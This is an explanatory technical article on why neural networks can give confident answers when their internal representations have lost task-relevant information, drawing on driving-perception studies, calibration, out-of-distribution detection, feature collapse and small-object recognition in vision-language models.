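# Finding the inputs on which a model's internal representations degrade while its outputs stay confident

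## What it means for a representation to degrade

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a long list of numbers at each layer and computes its answer from the last list. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer, also called its features or hidden state. It is a vector, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A representation is degraded when it doesn't hold the information the task needs in readable form, or holds it much less accurately than representations of ordinary inputs do. The network still produces an answer, often with as much confidence as usual, which gives the people or systems using it no sign of the problem.

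### A pedestrian who recedes

US regulators ask that a car's automatic emergency brakes avoid hitting a person standing on the road ahead at 62 miles per hour (about 100 km/h). Even if the brakes react at once, a forward-facing camera has to detect the person at roughly 50 metres. *Descriptor* (Arbez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a dataset of thermal and ordinary road images, gives the person's height in pixels as f × H × N / (D × S), where f is the focal length, H the person's height, N the number of pixel rows in the image, D the distance and S the height of the sensor chip. At 50 metres, a 1.75-metre adult is 28.8 pixels tall on one of the paper's thermal sensors, and a one-metre child is 16.5. Because height in pixels is inversely proportional to distance, the adult shrinks to 10 pixels at about 144 metres.

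*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) traces how a frame passes through a vision-language model, a network that takes an image and a question and answers in words. A vision encoder cuts the frame into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector converts these vectors into the format a language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question, "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" The model then computes the next word from only the final vector at the last position in the sequence. The output layer multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights, which gives each word in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If "Yes" has a logit of 1, "No" has a logit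 of 5 and the rest are negligible, "No" receives a probability of 98 percent.

That 98 percent is the model's confidence. No step in the computation checks whether the frame contained enough pixels to answer the question, and the softmax distributes 100 percent among the available words for any vector it receives.

*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models on such questions, using simulated scenes in which a person stood at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres or was absent. At long range, models that failed to detect the person defaulted to "No". This was always wrong because every scene at those distances contained a person, so accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing. On the empty simulated roads, all nine models answered this question correctly every time. Human volunteers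 averaged 95.7 percent over the six distances, and the best small model averaged 71.5 percent.

The answers suggest, but cannot alone establish, that these models represented a distant pedestrian and an empty road the same way. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "No" to almost every scene, near or far, yet counted pedestrians better than any other small model in the comparison, so it was retaining at least some of the information. The benchmark also scored the chosen word and not its probability, so it doesn't show how confident the wrong answers were. Finding out what information a model has lost requires examining its internal vectors.

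### Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer, like the 98 percent above, or the number it gives when asked how sure it is. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) prompted eleven language models to state their confidence. Stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while accuracy was 79 percent. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2 percent, but the true probability of a correct guess was 9.6 percent.

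A model can be well calibrated over a whole set of inputs but badly calibrated on part of it. Suppose a detector reports 90 percent confidence on each of 1,000 frames. It is right on 855 of the 900 frames with a near pedestrian and on 45 of the 100 with a distant one. Overall it is right on exactly 90 percent, which is perfect calibration, even though it is wrong on most of the frames with a distant pedestrian. Valentin (2022) gives a similar example in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* and therefore asks for calibration tests within subgroups.

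An input is in-distribution if it resembles the reference data, usually the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships. For these networks, new photographs from CIFAR-10 are in-distribution, and pictures of bedrooms and towers are OOD. An OOD score is a number meant to be higher for inputs that resemble the reference data less.

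The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score that ranks the unfamiliar picture above the familiar one in nine random pairs out of ten has an AUROC of 0.9; guessing gives 0.5. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports AUROCs for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. One method reached 0.498 on a network that classified the familiar photographs with 93.6 percent accuracy. On a network with a constraint on its representations, it reached 0.959, with 95.7 percent accuracy. The two networks also differed in architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference, but the lower figure shows that a network can be accurate on familiar inputs while its representations are useless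 for recognising unfamiliar ones.

Being out-of-distribution (OOD) and having a degraded representation are separate properties of an input. In the thermal test data that Arbez and colleagues examined, more than 35 percent of the annotated people were at most 29 pixels tall. Small pedestrians are common in driving data but may still be too small for the encoder to represent well.

### Four combinations, one of them silent

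A representation can be sound or degraded, and the confidence that comes with it high or low. For the question about the pedestrian, the combinations look like this:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound representation | Person at 10 metres, "Yes" at 99 percent | Person at 10 metres, "Yes" at 55 percent |
| Degraded representation | Person at 50 metres, "No" at 98 percent | Person at 50 metres, "No" at 52 percent |

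Suppose the car slows down or takes another look whenever confidence is under 80 percent. The rule catches both cases in the right-hand column. The caution is appropriate for the distant pedestrian, but for the near one it is unnecessary and takes a little extra time. The near pedestrian at 99 percent needs no warning. The distant pedestrian at 98 percent is a case of silent degradation, because a warning is needed but the confidence is too high to trigger the rule.

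An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score, so a person it misses has no score. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), some pedestrian detectors miss some pedestrians in the foreground even when the confidence threshold is as low as 0.01.

A sound representation does not guarantee a right answer. In the probing study, Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish perceptual failure, where the information is not readable in the final vector, from cognitive failure, where it is readable but the model still picks the wrong word. Both look the same from outside because the answer is wrong in either case. A better vision encoder may help with perceptual failure, while better training of the link between image and language may help with cognitive failure.

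### Collapse and outlying representations

If a representation has only two numbers, each input can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. In this example, frames of empty road form a cloud of dots on the left, and frames with a pedestrian form a cloud on the right. The output layer is a vertical line between the clouds, and the model's confidence grows with a dot's distance from that line.

As the pedestrian walks away from the car, the dot may drift left into the middle of the empty-road cloud. The representation has then collapsed, meaning that inputs that need different answers receive nearly the same vector. The dot looks like any other in that cloud, and nothing computed from it alone can reveal the pedestrian.

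A mattress on the road, an object missing from the training data, may produce a dot near the top edge of the sheet, far from both clouds but well to the left of the line. The output layer then reports an empty road with high confidence. Measuring the dot's distance from the reference frames would show that none are nearby, which makes this an outlying representation. It counts as degraded only if the needed information can't be read from it. The dot for a pedestrian in an odd costume might land just as high but to the right of the line, and the answer would be correct.

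Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network to separate two clouds of points in a plane, then fed it a grid of unrelated points, one marked with a star. The network squeezed the plane almost onto a single line, and the star, which had started far from the data, ended up on top of one of the classes. An obvious outlier can therefore collapse onto the features of familiar data as it passes through a network. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that once OOD inputs have collapsed in this way, detecting them from high-level representations is impossible.

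*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks trained on ordinary street scenes were tested on real obstacles absent from the training images. Softmax confidence was low only at the borders between classes. In a network that instead used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, the similarity was clearly low at the misclassified obstacles. With 19 classes to choose from, that network still classified 56 percent of obstacle pixels as drivable ground, compared with 63 to 77 percent for the other networks, so the low similarity was more useful as a warning than the classification was.

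Some merging of inputs is desirable. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) lists ignoring irrelevant detail as a strength of classifiers. A pedestrian detector, for instance, can usefully give the same vector to a red coat and a blue coat. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse, in which distinct inputs receive identical features, to neural collapse, in which a trained classifier gives inputs of the same class similar features. Merging is harmful when the inputs should get different answers, so the definition of degradation has to include the task.

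### What one can measure

The most direct test is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from the representation. A linear probe computes Wf + b, where f is the representation vector, rescaled so that each dimension has the same spread, and W and b are learned. Theodoridis and colleagues trained such probes to separate simulated scenes that were identical except for the pedestrian. In the middle-to-late layers of the encoder, the probes were close to perfect at 5 to 20 metres and less accurate at 30 to 50, so the loss begins in the encoder. Later layers recovered some of the lost accuracy. In the model Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy at 50 metres rose by 32 percent between the first and last layers of the language model.

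That recovery is a reason to be careful with the word "lost". A later layer cannot recreate a pedestrian that left no trace in the earlier ones, so the information must have been there in a form the probe could not use. One likely cause is that these probes read an average over all patches, and even at 30 metres the pedestrian's box covers only about 0.2 percent of the frame (49 by 92 pixels out of 1920 by 1080). Low accuracy therefore shows only that one kind of probe fails to read the information. Even when accuracy is high, the model may not use the information that the probe finds.

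A probe can also predict failure itself. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines VGGT, a model that estimates camera positions and three-dimensional shape from photographs. A probe on its internal features correctly classified 87.5 percent of image pairs as successes or failures. Classifying by the model's own confidence, with a threshold that flagged about as many pairs, was correct for 74.0 percent, so the features held evidence of failure that was missing from the output.

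Another approach measures the distance between the vectors of two inputs that should receive different answers. A distance near zero indicates collapse. Valentin requires the distance between two representations to be at least some constant times the distance between the inputs, and at most some larger constant times it. To test for collapse in practice, he withholds the data in the top and bottom tenths of a variable's range of values, such as an aircraft's offset from the runway's centre line, and retrains the model on the rest. He then finds the interval that contains 98 percent of the training representations. If more than 2 percent of the withheld cases fall inside it, the model has mapped new situations onto old ones. The method needs inputs whose difference is known, so it is better suited to bench testing than to use in a moving car.

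One can compute distance from the reference data for a single input as it arrives, without such pairs. This distance flags the mattress but misses the collapsed pedestrian, and it raises false alarms because an unusual vector may be fully usable. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, adding feature distance to confidence did not help find errors. The two scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.39, so distance varied in ways that confidence did not, but the study suggests that this extra variation may be mostly noise for finding errors.

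The norm, or length, of the vector takes even less computation but is harder to interpret, because a short vector can retain its information even when the model's confidence is low. If every vector in a set shrank to a tenth of its length, a classifier with suitably rescaled weights would separate the classes as well as before. But the model's own output layer has fixed weights, so its logits would move closer together and its confidence would drop.

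Effective rank measures how many directions a group of vectors really uses. It is computed from the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which measure the spread along each independent direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p). Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 99 and 1 percent give about 1.06. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) pairs a version of this measure with the average cosine similarity between vectors, which approaches 1 when they all point the same way. Neither measure changes when all the vectors are scaled by the same factor.

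A fall in effective rank is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove failure. *SADL* (2026) reports effective rank together with cosine similarity, scale and prediction error, and its criterion for a drop in rank does not require task failure. *RankMe* (2022) found that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warns against comparing ranks across training methods. Effective rank is computed over a group of inputs, so it cannot flag a single frame.

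### Describing a region of inputs

All these measurements apply only to the inputs tested. To state where degradation begins, we need a way to describe a region of inputs, and raw pixels do not provide one. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 has about 6.2 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible frames has some 15 million digits. For a text of 1,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number has about 5,000 digits. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor guide. Valentin insists that distance between inputs must reflect meaning, but removing a person 29 pixels tall barely changes a frame, while a passing cloud changes nearly every pixel.

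The workable alternative is to describe inputs by properties that we can vary or name, such as an object's size in the image, the length of a text or the notation it uses. Inputs that share such a property form a slice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) plots effective rank against magnification for models that analyse microscope images of tissue, using 10,000 image patches at each of seven magnifications. For models trained at a single magnification, effective rank fell smoothly as the magnification of the test images moved away from the one used in training.

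Sometimes a boundary has to be stated using two properties, such as distance and camera. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) simulated cameras with different pixel sizes and found that the distance at which the detection score for cars fell to 0.5 ranged from 55 to 110 metres. A limit in metres is therefore of little use unless the camera is also specified. Arbez and colleagues calculated that the same adult at 50 metres is 28.8 pixels tall on one of their sensors and 40.8 on the other. Height in pixels is closer to what the network receives, so a limit stated in pixels should carry over better between cars with different cameras.

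The slices also have to be narrow. *Too Far to See?* (2017) cites a detector whose average miss rate on a standard benchmark was 3.3 percent for pedestrians at least 80 pixels tall and 60.5 percent for all smaller ones. Detection breaks down somewhere below 80 pixels, but the slice is too wide to show at what height.

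## How a degraded representation still yields a confident answer

A softmax gives a high probability only when one logit is well above the others, so a degraded representation yields a confident answer only if it still produces that gap. In some networks, the gap grows as an input moves away from the training data. The gap can also stay wide for an input close to the training data, if the network loses the information that distinguishes it from a common input and gives both the same vector.

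### Far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The other steps mostly multiply by fixed weights and add fixed constants. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network computes a single linear formula, weights times input plus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the formula changes. These changes divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with one formula.

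Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this structure can drive a network's confidence towards 1 as an input is scaled up. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and return, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are the weights and constant for that class in that region. The gap between classes k and l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). The first term grows in proportion to α while the constants stay fixed, so the leading class's gap over every other class keeps growing and its probability approaches 1.

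With two classes whose logits are 2a and a, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5 and 0.99995 at a = 10. Only the scale of the input has changed, and this adds no evidence about its class.

The theorem has an exception for ties. If two classes have identical weights in an outer region, their logits grow at the same rate and neither class comes to dominate the other. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) give an example with three classes and a single input in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but consider it highly unlikely that every outer region would have a tie unless training enforced it. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a trained network by dividing its logits by a constant, only means that the same confidence is reached at a larger α. The problem does depend on the architecture, however. Hein and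 colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose features fade with distance from stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

The construction was then tested on trained networks by scaling up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for an ordinary network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise raised its median factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect.

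Newer networks often replace the ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, which the theorem does not cover. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small GELU network to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. At x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000, it returned about 1,100, and about the same at −200. Its output grew roughly linearly in both directions, as a ReLU network's would. This regression network outputs a quantity, not class probabilities, but logits that grew in the same way would push a classifier's confidence towards 1.

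### Bounded pixels and normalised vectors

The proof relies on scaling inputs by an arbitrarily large α, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. When they clipped their scaled noise to this range, ordinary networks were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images.

Real but unrelated pictures had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9 percent on its own test photographs and 80 percent on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes. Training a network to be cautious about unfamiliar images does not always prevent this overconfidence. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows a picture of a chimpanzee that received low confidence from a network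 trained this way until each pixel was changed by at most 1 percent of its range.

The transformers behind today's language models take tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can feed in the same word at ten times its size. Most of these models also normalise the final vector before the output layer, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and then applying learned weights. Multiplying the vector by ten before this step therefore has almost no effect on the result. The normalised vector has a maximum length, and the gap between two words' logits cannot exceed that length times the distance between the two words' rows in the output table. This limit can still allow high confidence, because a gap of 4 gives the higher-scoring word 98 percent of the two words' combined probability.

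In any case, distance of this kind cannot account for the pedestrian at 50 metres, whose presence barely changes the frame.

### Sharing a vector with a common input

The output layer receives only the final vector, so two inputs with the same final vector get the same logits and the same confidence. If one of them is a common, easy case on which the model has learned to be confident, the model will be equally confident on the other.

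Suppose a model maps 1,000 training frames to the same vector. In 980 of them the road is empty, so the correct answer is "No", and in the other 20 there is a distant pedestrian. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. If the model gives "No" the probability p, the average for these frames is −0.98 ln p − 0.02 ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.098 at p = 0.98, so training pushes the model towards 98 percent confidence in "No". That confidence is calibrated, because "No" is right for 98 percent of the frames that share the vector, but the answer is wrong for all 20 frames with a pedestrian.

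Recalibrating the model afterwards cannot fix this. Any correction computed from the vector or the logits changes all 1,000 frames equally, so it cannot lower the confidence on the 20 pedestrians without lowering it on the 980 empty roads. Testing calibration within subgroups would reveal the problem in the 20 pedestrian frames, but only if someone had labelled the frames by distance.

The model's confidence increases as the hidden case becomes rarer in the training data. With one pedestrian per 1,000 frames, the best value of p rises to 99.9 percent. Because this confidence reflects the mix of cases in the training data, it stays the same when the mix on the road is different. In a town where 30 percent of the frames sharing this vector contained a pedestrian, the model's confidence would still be 98 percent, but it would be right 70 percent of the time.

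The confidence can stay almost the same even if the vectors differ slightly. For two classes, a confidence of 98 percent corresponds to a logit gap of about 3.89. If the faint trace of a pedestrian narrows the gap by 0.1, the confidence drops to 97.8 percent, a change too small for any sensible threshold to detect.

### Different images with the same features

Researchers have searched directly for such coincidences, which they call feature collisions. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) traces one kind to the ReLU. If a layer's values before the ReLU are 3 and −5 for one image and 3 and −10 for another, the layer outputs 3 and 0 for both, and every later layer gives identical results for the two images. An image can therefore change a great deal without affecting the output, as long as the positive values stay fixed and the negative ones stay negative.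 The layer inputs that meet these conditions form a flat-sided region. If the layer has d inputs and N positive units, with N smaller than d, the region generally extends in at least d − N dimensions.

To find such images, Li and colleagues chose a target image, started from a different one and adjusted its pixels until its features nearly matched the target's. They repeated this to get several images, treated those as the corners of a region, and drew 2,000 random mixtures of them. They first used a 7 as the target for a network that classified handwritten digits with 96.64 percent accuracy. The network classified all 2,000 mixtures as 7 with a confidence of 1.0, even when the corners clearly didn't look like 7s to a person. VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, also gave every mixture the target's class. In one test, they built the images from patches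 of real photographs, starting from a church and matching the features of a cleaver. The results were classified as cleavers with an average confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.999 for the real cleaver. The drop suggests that confidence falls when the features match less closely.

These matches are approximate, and the mechanism depends on the activation function. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to find exact matches. For example, a layer that receives two pixel values and outputs only their sum gives 8 for both (3, 5) and (4, 4). Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the input leaves the output unchanged. Directions like this form the layer's null space. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs always has at least one such direction, because it has too few outputs to reflect every possible change in the input.

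Their method, null-space search, computes these directions for a network's first layer and adds one of them to an image at any chosen strength. If x is the image, W the layer's weights and φ such a direction, then (x + βφ)W = xW for every strength β. All later layers receive the same numbers, so the prediction and its confidence stay the same even when the added pattern makes the picture unrecognisable. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 84 independent directions of this kind in its first layer, and ViT-Base, a vision transformer, has 13. VGG-16 and ViT-Large have none there, though some of their later layers do. Using a later layer is harder because one must find an image that produces the required change at that depth. The collisions are exact in theory and accurate to rounding error in practice. When given only the null-space patterns, ResNet-50 produced values no larger than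 about 10^(−14).

Both methods prove that an image network can assign full confidence to a picture whose content is gone. Ozbulak and colleagues leave open how often this happens without deliberate construction. Their colliding images differ by a pattern chosen to leave the first layer's output unchanged. A missed pedestrian would be a collision of this kind only if the difference between the frames with and without the person lay in that layer's null space, and neither paper tested such differences. Partial merging in later layers seems a more plausible cause, since probe accuracy on driving scenes fell with distance inside the encoder and partly recovered afterwards.

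### Prompts almost never share a vector exactly

For text, exact collisions are practically impossible. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a standard language model almost surely gives any two different prompts different final vectors. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth (real-analytic) that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Some weights separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random initialisation lands in the zero-volume set with probability zero, and gradient descent does not move the weights there.

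The same paper compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collision. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for a collision. The researchers also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the small model GPT-2, using the hidden states at every position in one layer.

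This rules out the strictest version of the shared-vector account for language models, but not the version that matters for confidence. The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but sets no minimum on how much. A difference also has no effect on the answer if the output layer doesn't respond to it. Suppose two prompts have the vectors (5, 0.1) and (5, 0.7), and the logits depend only on the first number. The vectors are 0.6 apart, so anyone with access to them can tell the prompts apart, but the model gives both the same answer with the same confidence. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the cause is not missing information. If so, a degraded representation still contains the information, but in a form that the rest of the model, or a simple probe, cannot use.

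### When strange inputs lower the confidence

There is also good evidence that strange inputs do not always produce confident answers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs grow less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that means giving each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the optimal constant solution for a network trained on it is 10 percent for each class, the least confident prediction possible.

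The study covered eight datasets, convolutional image networks and a small language model, and three training objectives. To measure how much a set of inputs differed from the training set, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, then averaged the probability it gave that each new input was new. A value of 0.5 meant that the sets were indistinguishable and 1 that they were perfectly separable. As this value rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the constant, for sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet objects as well as for blurred or noisy photographs.

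In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a trained layer's weights respond strongly to only the few directions that the training data occupy. Features of strange inputs lie partly outside these directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a shorter vector. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. In the later layers little of the input's own signal remains, and the output comes mostly from the biases, the fixed constants that each layer adds. When Kang and colleagues set the features near the end of the network to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the optimal constant. If the signal in a two-class network gives a logit gap of 4 and the biases favour neither class, the confidence is 98 percent. It falls to 88 percent when the signal halves and to 60 percent when a tenth of the signal remains.

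This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues increase the input's size without changing its direction, so the signal grows, while Kang and colleagues change its content, and the signal shrinks. Part of Rocha and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that normalisation layers keep activations within limits. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without such layers.

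In two experiments, the predictions did not drift toward the constant. One used adversarial inputs, handwritten digits with small changes calculated to cause errors. Their features were longer than those of ordinary digits at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The other used a network that estimated a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces had the expected effect, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, made the features longer and the estimated ages higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. On that reading, an input that is unusual overall can still strongly display a pattern the weights respond to, in which case confidence need not fall.

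The results are averages over whole datasets, so they can hide individual inputs that receive confident wrong answers. The evidence on text comes from one set of product reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. This choice may exaggerate the drift, because misclassified inputs tend to receive lower confidence anyway.

The constant can also be a confident answer. Kang and colleagues describe it as typically spread over many labels, which is true when the labels are balanced. In a dataset where 98 percent of frames show an empty road, the best constant is "No" with 98 percent confidence. A frame whose signal faded completely would receive that same answer, so the drift would produce silent degradation. In Kang and colleagues' work, the drift made a model abstain instead, because they chose a training objective whose best constant was abstention.

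Regression networks have a similar problem. If a network that estimates distances were trained on examples averaging 30 metres, its estimates would drift towards 30 metres on unfamiliar frames, with no probability to show that anything was wrong. Rocha and colleagues argue that falling back to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than producing absurd values, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion.

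### Removing the evidence step by step

Researchers can also remove evidence from a model's input and measure how its confidence changes. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tested the language model gpt-4o-mini on 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a paragraph containing the answer. The model received the whole paragraph, the first 50, 30 or 10 percent of it, or none of it. It answered each question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Confidence here means the share of the ten answers that matched the most frequent one, so it measures consistency and not the softmax probability of a word.

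The clearest results come from 148 questions that the model needed the paragraph to answer correctly. With the full paragraph, the model gave the same correct answer all ten times, so accuracy and confidence both started at 1. As the text was removed, accuracy fell to 0.05 and confidence fell to 0.52, only about half as far as it should have.

The way van Buuren selected these questions affects both numbers. A question qualified only if accuracy fell by at least 0.6 without the paragraph, so a low final accuracy was partly built in. The model's answers also had to vary without the paragraph, which excluded the most overconfident cases. The sampling temperature of 0.7 favours likely words, which raises consistency a little. In the full set of 400 questions, confidence also fell much more slowly than accuracy.

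Entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, tracked accuracy more closely than confidence did. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. If five of the ten answers agree, confidence is 0.5 whether the other five agree with one another or are all different. Entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. With half of the paragraph available, entropy explained 24.3 percent of the variation in accuracy across the full set and confidence explained 18.6 percent, so neither explained most of the variation.

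Neither measure helps when the model is consistently wrong. For 41 of the 400 questions, it answered correctly with the paragraph but consistently gave one wrong answer without it. One question was what AFC stands for. With a paragraph about the Super Bowl, the model correctly answered American Football Conference. Without it, the model answered Asian Football Confederation, with a confidence of 1.0 and an entropy of zero. Van Buuren suggests that the softmax may be partly responsible because it concentrates probability on the leading answer, but the learned logits must already favour that answer, since equal logits would give a flat distribution. The bare question is the same whether the person means American or Asian football, so a model that has learned to associate it with one of them will give the same answer with equal confidence in both cases.

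## Small and distant objects

Van Buuren removed evidence by deleting text. Distance has the same effect in a photograph, because a faraway object covers few pixels. The model can then miss details it needs to answer a question about the object. The details may never reach the model, the vision encoder may fail to encode them in a form that later layers can read, or the language model may receive them in readable form but not use them. The answer can be equally wrong and confident in all three cases, but a sharper photo only helps in the first.

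### A car 20 pixels wide

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) shows how online services shrink a photo before the model receives it. In its example, someone asks for the colour of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. Recent Claude models take at most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens. A visual token is the vector that stands for one square of the image, in this case 28 by 28 pixels. For this photo, the token limit is the tighter one. The tokens cover about 3.75 million pixels and the photo has 48 million, so each side has to shrink to about 28 percent of its length. This leaves the car about 6 pixels wide and reduces a 20-by-20 square of the photo from 400 pixels to about 30.

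OpenAI's default setting keeps images at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so it rejects this photo, which needs 47,000. OpenAI's "high" setting accepts the photo but shrinks it to at most 2,500 patches, which leaves the car less than 5 pixels wide. Google's Gemini turns any image into at most 1,120 tokens by default. Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers, but Vohra and Xu estimate from their tests that one Gemini model keeps a long side of 2,300 to 2,600 pixels, so the car would again be about 6 pixels wide.

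Detail lost when an image is shrunk cannot be recovered from the shrunken image. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, prove that enlarging the shrunken image or drawing a grid over it adds no information about the objects in it. A crop from the original photo can add some.

### Sharing a token with the background

The car now fills about 4 percent of one token's square, and asphalt fills the rest. The encoder represents both with a single vector. Shi and colleagues measure an object's size as the number of tokens it spans per side, S = m × s / t, where m is the object's side in pixels in the original image, s is the image's scale factor, and t is the token's side in pixels. For the car, S is 20 × 0.28 / 28, or 0.2. In tests of twelve models, the S at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, so the car is near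 the bottom of that range or below it.

The required size depends on the model as well as on the image. Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to find 90 percent of the targets with 90 percent precision, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29 with the same number of tokens per image. The number of tokens needed to show an image grows with the square of S. One architectural drawing in the study measured 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, and its 74-pixel symbols shrank to about 13 pixels (S = 0.40) when the whole sheet was fitted into 2,500 tokens. Showing the whole sheet at S = 1.5 takes about 35,000 tokens, or 14 times as many.

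Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Visible Pixel*, tested how small an object models can recognise. They placed letters, shapes and objects between 4 and 48 pixels in size on canvases of 448 by 448 pixels, small enough that no service shrinks them. Recognition levelled off at about 12 pixels, less than the side of a typical 14- or 16-pixel patch. Tasks that also required counting, ordering or spatial reasoning stayed difficult at larger sizes.

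Some systems then average all the patch vectors into one vector for the whole image, a step called pooling. If a change to an object alters M of the N vectors, the average moves by only M/N of the average amount those M vectors moved. With one affected patch out of 729, that is 0.14 percent. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) measures the consequences in an encoder with fixed weights. Each image contained one small coloured shape, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour or its shape. A classifier had to name the small shape's colour and shape correctly both in the image and in an edited copy with a different right answer. Guessing succeeds 2.8 percent of the time.

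A classifier that read the plain average of the patch vectors scored 3.5 percent. One that read a weighted average, with weights learned to pick out the relevant patches, scored 93.5 percent, and one given the patches at the target's true location scored 99.3 percent. All three used the same encoder, so the patch vectors contained the information and plain averaging obscured it. When the target stood alone, every classifier scored at least 99.6 percent, so the clutter caused the errors, not the target's size alone. The differences were smaller on natural photos. On pairs of questions about the colours of two objects of the same kind, the plain average scored 4.3 percent, the learned weighting 17 percent and the true location 33 percent. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to noisy labels and objects with several colours.

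These results support the earlier suspicion that averaging caused part of the drop in probe accuracy on distant pedestrians. They also matter for any OOD score computed from one pooled vector, because a distant pedestrian would barely change that vector.

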